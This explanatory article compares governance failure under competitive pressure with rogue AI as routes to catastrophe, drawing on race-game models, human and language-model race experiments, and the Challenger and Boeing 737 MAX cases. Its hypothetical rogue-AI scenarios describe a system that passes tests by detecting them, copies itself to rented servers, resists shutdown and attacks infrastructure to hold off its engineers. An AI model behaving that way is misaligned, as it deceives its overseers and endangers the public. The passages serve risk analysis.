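# Human governance failure under competitive pressure as a route to AI catastrophe, compared with rogue AI

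## The claim and the two pathways it compares

Researchers who study large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) often separate two ways it could lead to disaster. In the first, a rogue AI pursues aims its operators did not intend and acts against their attempts to stop or correct it. The second is governance failure, which involves no rogue AI. Companies, armies and governments cut safeguards and hand judgement to AI because their rivals do, and the people or institutions that could prevent the harm fail to because their rules, incentives or oversight are too weak. Governance failure is driven by competitive pressure, the disadvantage an actor expects from being slower or more careful than its rivals. The contest is called a race when being first brings such a large advantage that rivals trade safety for speed.

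Some researchers hold that governance failure is more likely than rogue AI to cause an AI catastrophe, meaning a million or more deaths or comparable damage. This strong form of the claim needs different evidence from the weak form, which is only that governance failure is a serious pathway of its own, one that could end in catastrophe even if every AI system did what its operators wanted.

The weak form is easier to defend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat harmful human use, organisational failure, competitive deployment and misalignment (an AI system not trying to do what its operators want) as separate starting points that need not share causes or remedies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a policy version of the argument. It holds that several catastrophic risks are credible independently of one another, and that a race to artificial general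 intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) raises them because the racers put winning ahead of reducing risk. To reject the weak form, a critic would have to show that cutting safeguards never leads to catastrophe unless a misaligned system is also present, which is hard to show for, say, a war that automated defences start by mistake.

Statements of the strong form tend to be blunter and to have less support. The researcher Andrew Critch took the position early. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a podcast episode from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, he named the side effects of competition among many AIs and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argues that whatever harm a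 rogue AI might do is "far more likely at a much earlier stage" through people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. That group includes terrorists and fraudsters as well as careless firms, so the claim covers much more than governance failure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a deployment standard, argues from history that the worst financial crashes, medical scandals and industrial disasters came from "aligned actors operating inside broken institutions", with no rogue agent involved. The record is real, but it cannot settle the comparison and supports the weak form much better than the strong one, because those disasters happened before anyone had built an AI system capable of going rogue.

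### Two chains of events

In the governance pathway, one actor gains an advantage by dropping a safeguard that takes time or money, or by giving an AI system a decision that a person used to make. Rivals do the same to keep up, and the regulator lacks the staff or the mandate to stop them. When something fairly ordinary then goes wrong, nobody is in a position to catch it.

In a hypothetical case, two companies sell AI systems that balance the electricity supply of whole regions. At first, both require an engineer to approve every large disconnection. One company drops the rule and cuts its prices, and within a year the other does the same. During a hard winter, both systems respond to a fuel shortage as designed, by cutting power to some customers, but each system's cuts overload the other's lines. The resulting blackout covers half a continent for six weeks, even though neither system disobeyed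 an instruction.

The rogue pathway starts in training. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, and the system acquires an aim that fits the rewards but differs from what they wanted. Their tests fail to reveal the mismatch. After release, the system gains access to money, computers and machinery. Being switched off would defeat almost any aim, so the system resists shutdown. By the time its operators understand the problem, they can no longer stop it.

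In another invented case, a company that takes every precaution it knows of trains a system to run drug research, but the system ends up aiming to run as many experiments as possible. It passes every test for eighteen months because it behaves well whenever there are signs of a test. Once in use, it copies itself onto rented servers around the world. When engineers withdraw its access, it shuts down hospital and water networks to hold them off.

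Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, since both pathways can produce dangerous behaviour without malice, one through poorly specified objectives and the other through unsafe institutional incentives.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contains longer stories of both kinds. In "Automated Warfare", armies gradually phase out the human in the loop, the person who must approve a system's actions. Their leaders would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. A false alarm then sets off waves of automatic retaliation. In "Treacherous Turn", a company tests its system thoroughly and retrains it after each failure, but the system learns only to pass the tests.

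### A test for telling them apart

The two pathways differ in whether an AI system acted against its operators' intentions and whether people knowingly gave up a safeguard. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| | People kept their safeguards | People knowingly gave up a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI acted against its operators' intentions** | Neither pathway: an honest accident, or a criminal who uses AI as a weapon | Governance failure: the two grid companies |
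| **An AI acted against its operators' intentions** | Rogue AI: the cautious drug company | Mixed: a hurried developer releases a misaligned system |

The mixed cell is the hard case, and not an unusual one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how it could arise. Under the pressure of a race, a research team with weak safety habits mistakes gains in capability for gains in safety. Development speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the models, and the team releases a powerful system that escapes control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows that under especially bad competition some actors may even knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment. He also describes a feedback loop in which one competitor takes on more risk to protect its lead, the others match it, and the first then has reason to go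 further, until each must accept more risk or drop out.

How these cases are classified largely decides the argument. Counting them as governance failures makes the strong form true almost by definition, because a developer that releases a dangerous system has usually skipped some known precaution. If they count as rogue AI, the strong form has to rest entirely on disasters in which no AI misbehaved. It is better to ask what would have prevented the harm. If a slower developer would have found and fixed the misalignment, the race made the difference, but if nobody knew how to fix it at any speed, the race only made the disaster happen sooner. One reason some developers give for pressing ahead is that AI is coming whether or not they build it, so they would rather take part than watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, discuss this attitude in *Making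 Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that it partly explains how most AI laboratories behave, but do not think it is the biggest factor.

The second question also has a weakness. If humans lose influence slowly, as in what later writers called gradual disempowerment, there may be no moment when anyone knowingly gives anything up.

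### From a hostile machine to failures without a villain

For most of its history, the worry about AI catastrophe centred on a single machine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 and the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener in 1960, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate them. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system told to make paperclips, which eliminates humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. From about 2019 attention widened. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and Critch wrote scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence. Kasirzadeh herself contrasted the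 "decisive" hypothesis of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some shock brings it down. Her distinction concerns speed, though, and does not match the two pathways neatly, because a war between automated armies could be over in an afternoon without any rogue AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this wider view. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories describe only the last step in a causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology and the incentives around it shape each other. A structural risk has no single misuse or malfunction as its cause. Making an engineer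 more careful or stopping a criminal would substantially reduce an accident or misuse risk, but changing one actor's behaviour would barely affect a structural risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the avalanche off. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still dispute, the railways helped turn a crisis into a world war while working as intended.

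Their other example shows how easily a structural cause can be mistaken for an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. By the two-question test, this is purely a governance failure. But because the crash killed one person, it is evidence that the mechanism exists, not that it reaches catastrophic scale.

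Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ground into four sources of risk, each with its own kind of cause.

- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause: someone sets out to do harm with AI, for instance by engineering a pathogen.
- **AI race** has a structural one. Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, though this is in no one's interest.
- **Organisational risk** is accidental, and the comparison is with Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle: complex technology in the hands of organisations that may lack a strong safety culture.
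- **Rogue AI** has an internal cause, in the system itself. It may exploit a flawed objective, drift towards new goals, seek power as a means to other ends, or deceive its overseers.

Governance failure under competitive pressure includes the AI race and much of organisational risk. Malicious use belongs to neither pathway, unless a firm made it possible by skimping on security to save time.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They treat competitive pressure as an amplifier that makes all three more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. They add that most real cases will combine several causes. If they are right, the strong form of the claim compares a risk with an amplifier of risks, whose effect can't be measured separately from the risks it amplifies. The comparison still makes sense for disasters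 that competition produces without a misaligned system.

### What "more likely" depends on

The answer can change with how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes that include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophe as several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global order, and Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, while forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some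 of that gap may exist because specialists tend to give higher figures than practised forecasters.

Raising the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe lowers every estimate, but not by the same factor. To use invented numbers, if governance failures caused million-death disasters ten times as often as rogue AI did, but only 1% of those disasters went on to kill everyone, compared with 20% for rogue AI, then governance failure would be half as likely as rogue AI to cause extinction.

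There is some reason to expect a shift in that direction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why dispersed populations would all fail to survive or adapt, while an argument that there would be a terrible war does not. An AI that works against recovery would be part of the explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that oil spills and nuclear contamination, by contrast, do not resist the people cleaning them up. But existential catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which could happen through accumulated dependence on AI, without a disaster or anyone fighting back.

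The comparison also depends on the time horizon. Over a short period, governance failure is relatively more likely because it can cause a catastrophe with less capable AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that doomsday-machine scenarios are more likely with flawed, not very intelligent systems than with a superintelligence. Its example is the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is little more than a tape holding the conditions for setting off the bombs. A rogue AI has to be able to plan, conceal its aims and hold off its operators, so its share of the danger should grow as systems improve, unless methods of control improve faster. An estimate for 2030 may therefore be a poor guide to 2100. The timing of the two pathways is linked, because a race that weakens safeguards now also speeds up the development of systems capable of going rogue.

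## How a race makes rivals accept risks they would refuse alone

Suppose two firms are building the same powerful AI system, and the first to finish earns 100. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and cost each firm a further amount, C, whichever of them caused it. Each firm can work carefully or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 12%. If both are fast, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 20%.

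A firm's expected payoff is its chance of finishing first without a catastrophe, times 100, minus the chance of a catastrophe times C. When C is 60, two careful firms expect 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 60 = 47.8 each. The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm is careful** | 47.8 (rival 47.8) | 10.4 (rival 63.2) |
| **The firm is fast** | 63.2 (rival 10.4) | 28 (rival 28) |

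Each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and end up with 28 each, although each could have had 47.8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm with no rival would choose careful work. It would win at either speed, so it would expect 96.8 from careful work at 2% risk and only 80.8 from fast work at 12%.

The first firm to speed up gains 15.4, and its careful rival loses 37.4. Most of that loss, 31.4, comes from the rival's lower chance of winning the prize, and the other 6 is its share of the added danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly distinguishes the contest for the prize from the danger each laboratory creates for the others, in a model of AI laboratories.

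Against a careful rival, a careful firm expects 49 − 0.02C and a fast firm expects 70.4 − 0.12C, so care is the better choice once C passes 214. Against a fast rival, a careful firm expects 17.6 − 0.12C and a fast firm expects 40 − 0.2C, so care is better only once C passes 280. Between 214 and 280, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so mutual care and mutual racing are both stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a race between two states with a similar pair of thresholds, one for pausing together and one for pausing while the rival races on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, for which racing at full speed is also an equilibrium when the shared hazard is low.

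When C is 210, just below 214, each firm still does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Yet if both go fast, each expects to lose 2, while if both were careful, each would expect to gain 44.8.

Reducing the advantage of speed could also make mutual care stable. With C back at 60, this would happen if a single fast firm won at most 62.5% of the time, instead of 80%.

### Rivals, enmity and information

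*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

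A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is close to zero, skill barely separates the teams, and the only equilibrium (a set of choices where no team gains by changing its own choice alone) is for every team to take no precautions.

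The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its level slightly. This raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds risk in the one in n cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), falling to zero once μ is at least e × n.

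More teams and more enmity both push the risk up. The formulas give these disaster risks when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a race between two teams, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when everyone's capability is public, and from 33% to 19% when it is private.

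Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take greater risks when they know one another's capabilities. In their model, the most capable team always wins when this information is public, but its safety is limited by how close the second team is. The highest safety level it can choose and still stay ahead is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, that level is 0.3, so the team accepts a 70% risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when that capability is low, but such teams seldom win.

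Both patterns have exceptions. If capabilities are private, skill matters a great deal and enmity is moderate, extra teams make the race safer, because the best of five teams is rarely a weak one. With skill set at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Where skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is safer still. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

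Their enmity falls as C in the two-firm example rises. If winning has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, losing to a rival has a value of 0.375 when C is 60, so enmity is about 0.63. When C is 280, enmity is only 0.26. A worse catastrophe makes it matter less, by comparison, who wins, so the teams take more care. In both models, a large enough shared loss restrains the race.

### How many firms, and why they stay in

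In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they collectively put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

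They also find that above a critical market size, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

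Suppose two firms are racing to build a system that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whichever firm wins. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and each firm loses 500 if there is one. The winner's expected payoff is 80 − 100 = −20, and the loser's is −100. Both firms would prefer that nobody built the system, but a firm that is sure someone will build it would still rather win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms can spend some of them on precautions. The economists also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to move slowly, because its competitors then slow down too.

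Economists disagree about whether more rivals always means more danger. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each further one makes the players less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy too early or too late. Firms may rush to gain the advantage of moving first, especially when their technologies are similar, or they may wait so that they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves. The claim that two developers are more dangerous than one therefore has firmer support than any general rule that danger keeps rising with each further rival.

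### When the size of the loss drops out

It seems natural that some catastrophe must be bad enough to stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this can fail completely when everyone shares the loss. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability π and causes global ruin, at a cost of D to each player, with probability 1 − π. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I and receives a prize V, less a share S that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

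- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10, V is 100 and the winner takes everything. If D is 60, the leader expects 58 and the follower −12. If D is 600, the leader expects −50 and the follower −120. Leading is better by 70 in both cases, and would be for any other value of D. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a player deploys despite a negative expected value. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 27.5 when D is 60, and from 12.5 to 162.5 when D is 600. A greater catastrophe enlarges the region because it lowers the expected value of deploying without making anyone less willing to deploy.

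The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival is certain to deploy, so a player who holds back does not change the probability of ruin. In the two-firm example, a firm that stays careful against a fast rival cuts the risk from 20% to 12%, which makes care the better choice if C exceeds 280. If the risk stayed at 20% whatever the firm did, it would expect 16 − 0.2C from being careful and 40 − 0.2C from going fast, so going fast would be better by 24 at every value of C. If care cut the risk by one point, C would have to exceed 2,380 for care to be the better choice.

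The two models therefore differ over how much one actor's restraint reduces the total danger. Restraint by a small developer among many may hardly reduce it, while restraint by one of two leaders could reduce it a lot if the rival watches and reacts. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because their players choose whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one. The distinction is fair, but it means the cancellation describes players who have already given up on influencing each other. Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race has the same weakness, because it holds only if each side still expects the other to deploy after the disaster.

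In one variant, the loss again affects the decision, this time by adding to the pressure to deploy first. If a player believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, deploying first has an additional value of D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With D at 600 and a perceived edge of ten percentage points, this "saviour premium" is worth 60. The players most worried about ruin then have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they believe their own systems are safer. Two rivals can both believe this, though at least one must be wrong.

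A larger follower's share, S, has the opposite effect. As S approaches one half, the prize needed to make a player prefer leading rises without limit. A player who would do nearly as well by coming second has little reason to deploy a system it thinks is dangerous.

### A race game with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people respond to these incentives as the models predict. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant. The game is based on *To regulate or not* (2019), a theoretical model in which developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster but carry the resulting risk themselves.

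In every round, both players chose "safe" or "unsafe" at the same time. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more in the round itself, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end received 100 units, worth £2, or half of that after a tie. A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

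Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. The payoff for two who always chose unsafe depended heavily on the maximum risk, but the behaviour of the participants did not:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected payoff if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe moves people actually made |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 56% |

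Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People facing a 90% maximum did not play more safely than those facing 60%. A person's appetite for risk, which was measured before the race in a separate task with real money, did not predict how they would play. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe more often. But about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

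The study's main claims come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after seeing these results. The better supported claim is that one player's unsafe choice provokes the other to choose unsafe too. In the simpler regressions, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. But in a regression that allows for some pairs being riskier throughout, the association was weaker and narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.057).

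The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, and "drives" is too strong a word for it. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, those who were behind played unsafe more often, but this was significant only in the version of the analysis that also controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate pointed the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

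A more basic limit is that the experiment had no comparison group of people who developed the same technology alone, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. The setback also fell only on the winner, so a reckless player endangered nobody else, whereas the Armstrong, Tan and Bueno de Mesquita models centre on a shared catastrophe. The experiment still provides evidence that people in a race react to one another, and that many accept a large risk to themselves for a small prize.

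### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared the 340 human records with 420 from language models playing the same game, 60 from each of seven models. The team included both experimenters. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

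Even models whose average was close to the human one did not play like people. Individual people ranged almost all the way from cautious to reckless, while most of the models stayed within a narrow band. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. It predicted very little for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the two players mattered most.

Instructions affected the models far more than risk appetite affected people. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If someone let such a model choose a firm's pace, one sentence in the prompt could determine the choice.

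The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its behaviour also changed with the story around the game, even though the rules stayed the same. In one framing it never chose the unsafe move at any level of risk, while in others it chose it in up to about a third of its moves. The other models may well have understood more, but these comprehension results do not cover them.

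The team also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. This is only weak evidence against the theory that more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

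Pham and colleagues also reconstructed the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han had used to interpret their results, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn most. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe play rates of 99%, 98% and 2% when the maximum risk is 10%, 60% and 90%. The rates among human players were 64%, 56% and 56%, so people were more careful than predicted at 10% risk and more reckless at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model closer to the human data only by assuming much noisier behaviour.

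### What the models take for granted

In most of these models, the winner gets nearly everything, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A smaller prize would change the two-firm example considerably. If the loser received 30 and the winner 70, with C still at 60, a firm that broke away from mutual care would expect about 47.4 instead of 63.2, slightly less than the 47.8 it gets by staying careful. It would still do better to go fast against a rival who was already fast.

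The models also assume that both sides know the risk and agree on it. A developer who sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand will hurry with or without competition, and from outside looks the same as one who is afraid but feels trapped. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of competitive pressure. Better evidence would be a firm that dropped a precaution it believed in because a rival had dropped it. The models also treat each company or country as a single player with a single aim, which leaves out boards, regulators and employees who might refuse to go along. Finding out how real companies behave requires other kinds of evidence.

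None of the models estimates how likely a catastrophe is. The 60% for five teams in the Armstrong model follows from the scale chosen for skill and safety, and the 20% in the two-firm example is an input.

The models also don't show which pathway is more dangerous. In Tan's model, a misaligned AGI causes the ruin, and Armstrong and colleagues also had in mind powerful AI that escapes control. Both models' races end in the mixed case, so they explain why a rogue AI might get out as much as they explain governance failure.

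These models also assume that more caution would have prevented the harm. In the Armstrong model, total safety removes the risk entirely, and in Tan's, enough research time brings it arbitrarily close to zero, so every disaster in them results from haste. Suppose instead that careful developers still faced a 15% risk because nobody knew how to align such a system, while two racing developers faced 20%. The race would then account for only five of the 20 percentage points.

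## How organisations under pressure weaken their own safeguards

A company's level of safety results from many small decisions, often made by people who did not set the schedule, although the race models treat the company as a single player that picks the level. An engineer who reports a fault is in effect asking colleagues to delay a launch or disappoint a customer. If they act on the warning, the harm to the business is certain and immediate, while the accident they prevent might never have happened anyway. A deadline increases that harm, so managers demand stronger proof before they will listen.

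### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far, but forecasters expected a night well below freezing. NASA managers attacked the recommendation on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

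Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that a contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers had better evidence than they realised, because people on the call compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. Among those flights, temperature seemed to make little difference. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the undamaged flights, it found that heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

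The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch resulted from a gradual acceptance of risk. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She traced the decision back to 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion, but the engineers studied the damage, calculated that a safety margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they either found it within the range they had come to expect or widened the range. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: a group accepts a departure from its own standard so often that the departure becomes the standard. The engineers reported the erosion openly in the formal reviews before each launch, and the reviewers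 approved it.

Her account complicates the test for distinguishing governance failure from an honest accident, which is whether people knowingly gave up a safeguard. People at NASA knew that the joint was not performing as designed, but most of them did not believe they were giving up any safety. If the test required people to recognise the danger, it would miss the most common way safeguards disappear. It works better if it requires only that they knew about the departure from the standard.

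Competition was only part of the pressure on NASA. The agency was trying to win satellite launches from Europe's Ariane rocket, but it had also promised Congress a cheap shuttle that would fly up to 24 times a year. That promise would have led to a punishing schedule even without competition from Ariane.

### Accidents that need no rival

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce disasters however conscientious their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to pause, improvise or isolate a fault.

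His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light went out because the valve had lost the power that held it open, so the operators believed the valve had closed. A reading on another instrument led them to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the reactor core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

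Adding safeguards may not help, because every alarm or backup adds parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need to be managed in contradictory ways. People on the spot need the freedom to work out what is happening because the system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, then at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a more hopeful view. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both of Perrow's properties but rarely have serious accidents. They credited spare capacity, constant training and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. These safeguards take money or time, which a company in a race would find harder to spare than a navy or an air traffic control service, neither of which loses customers to a cheaper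 rival.

Perrow's argument gives a reason to doubt that competition is the root of such accidents, since a monopoly could run an equally dangerous plant. But competition can tighten the coupling. In the example of the two electricity grid companies, the companies' systems interacted from the start. While an engineer had to approve each large disconnection, someone had time to notice that one system's cuts were overloading the other's lines. Removing the approval to save money also removed the delay that had kept the interaction harmless.

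### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest industrial case of pressure from a named rival. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus planes. To win part of the order, Boeing offered a 737 with new engines, which was much quicker to develop than a new design. Its board approved the plane, which became the 737 MAX, in August.

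The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft if regulators required such training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new about how the plane flew. In 2013 staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more training and harder certification. In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

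By then the software had become more dangerous. Engineers had originally designed it to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of sensor agreed. To correct the plane's handling at low speed, they later let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. The officials who approved the manual did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials, though a jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

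Two internal warnings did not lead Boeing to redesign the software. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

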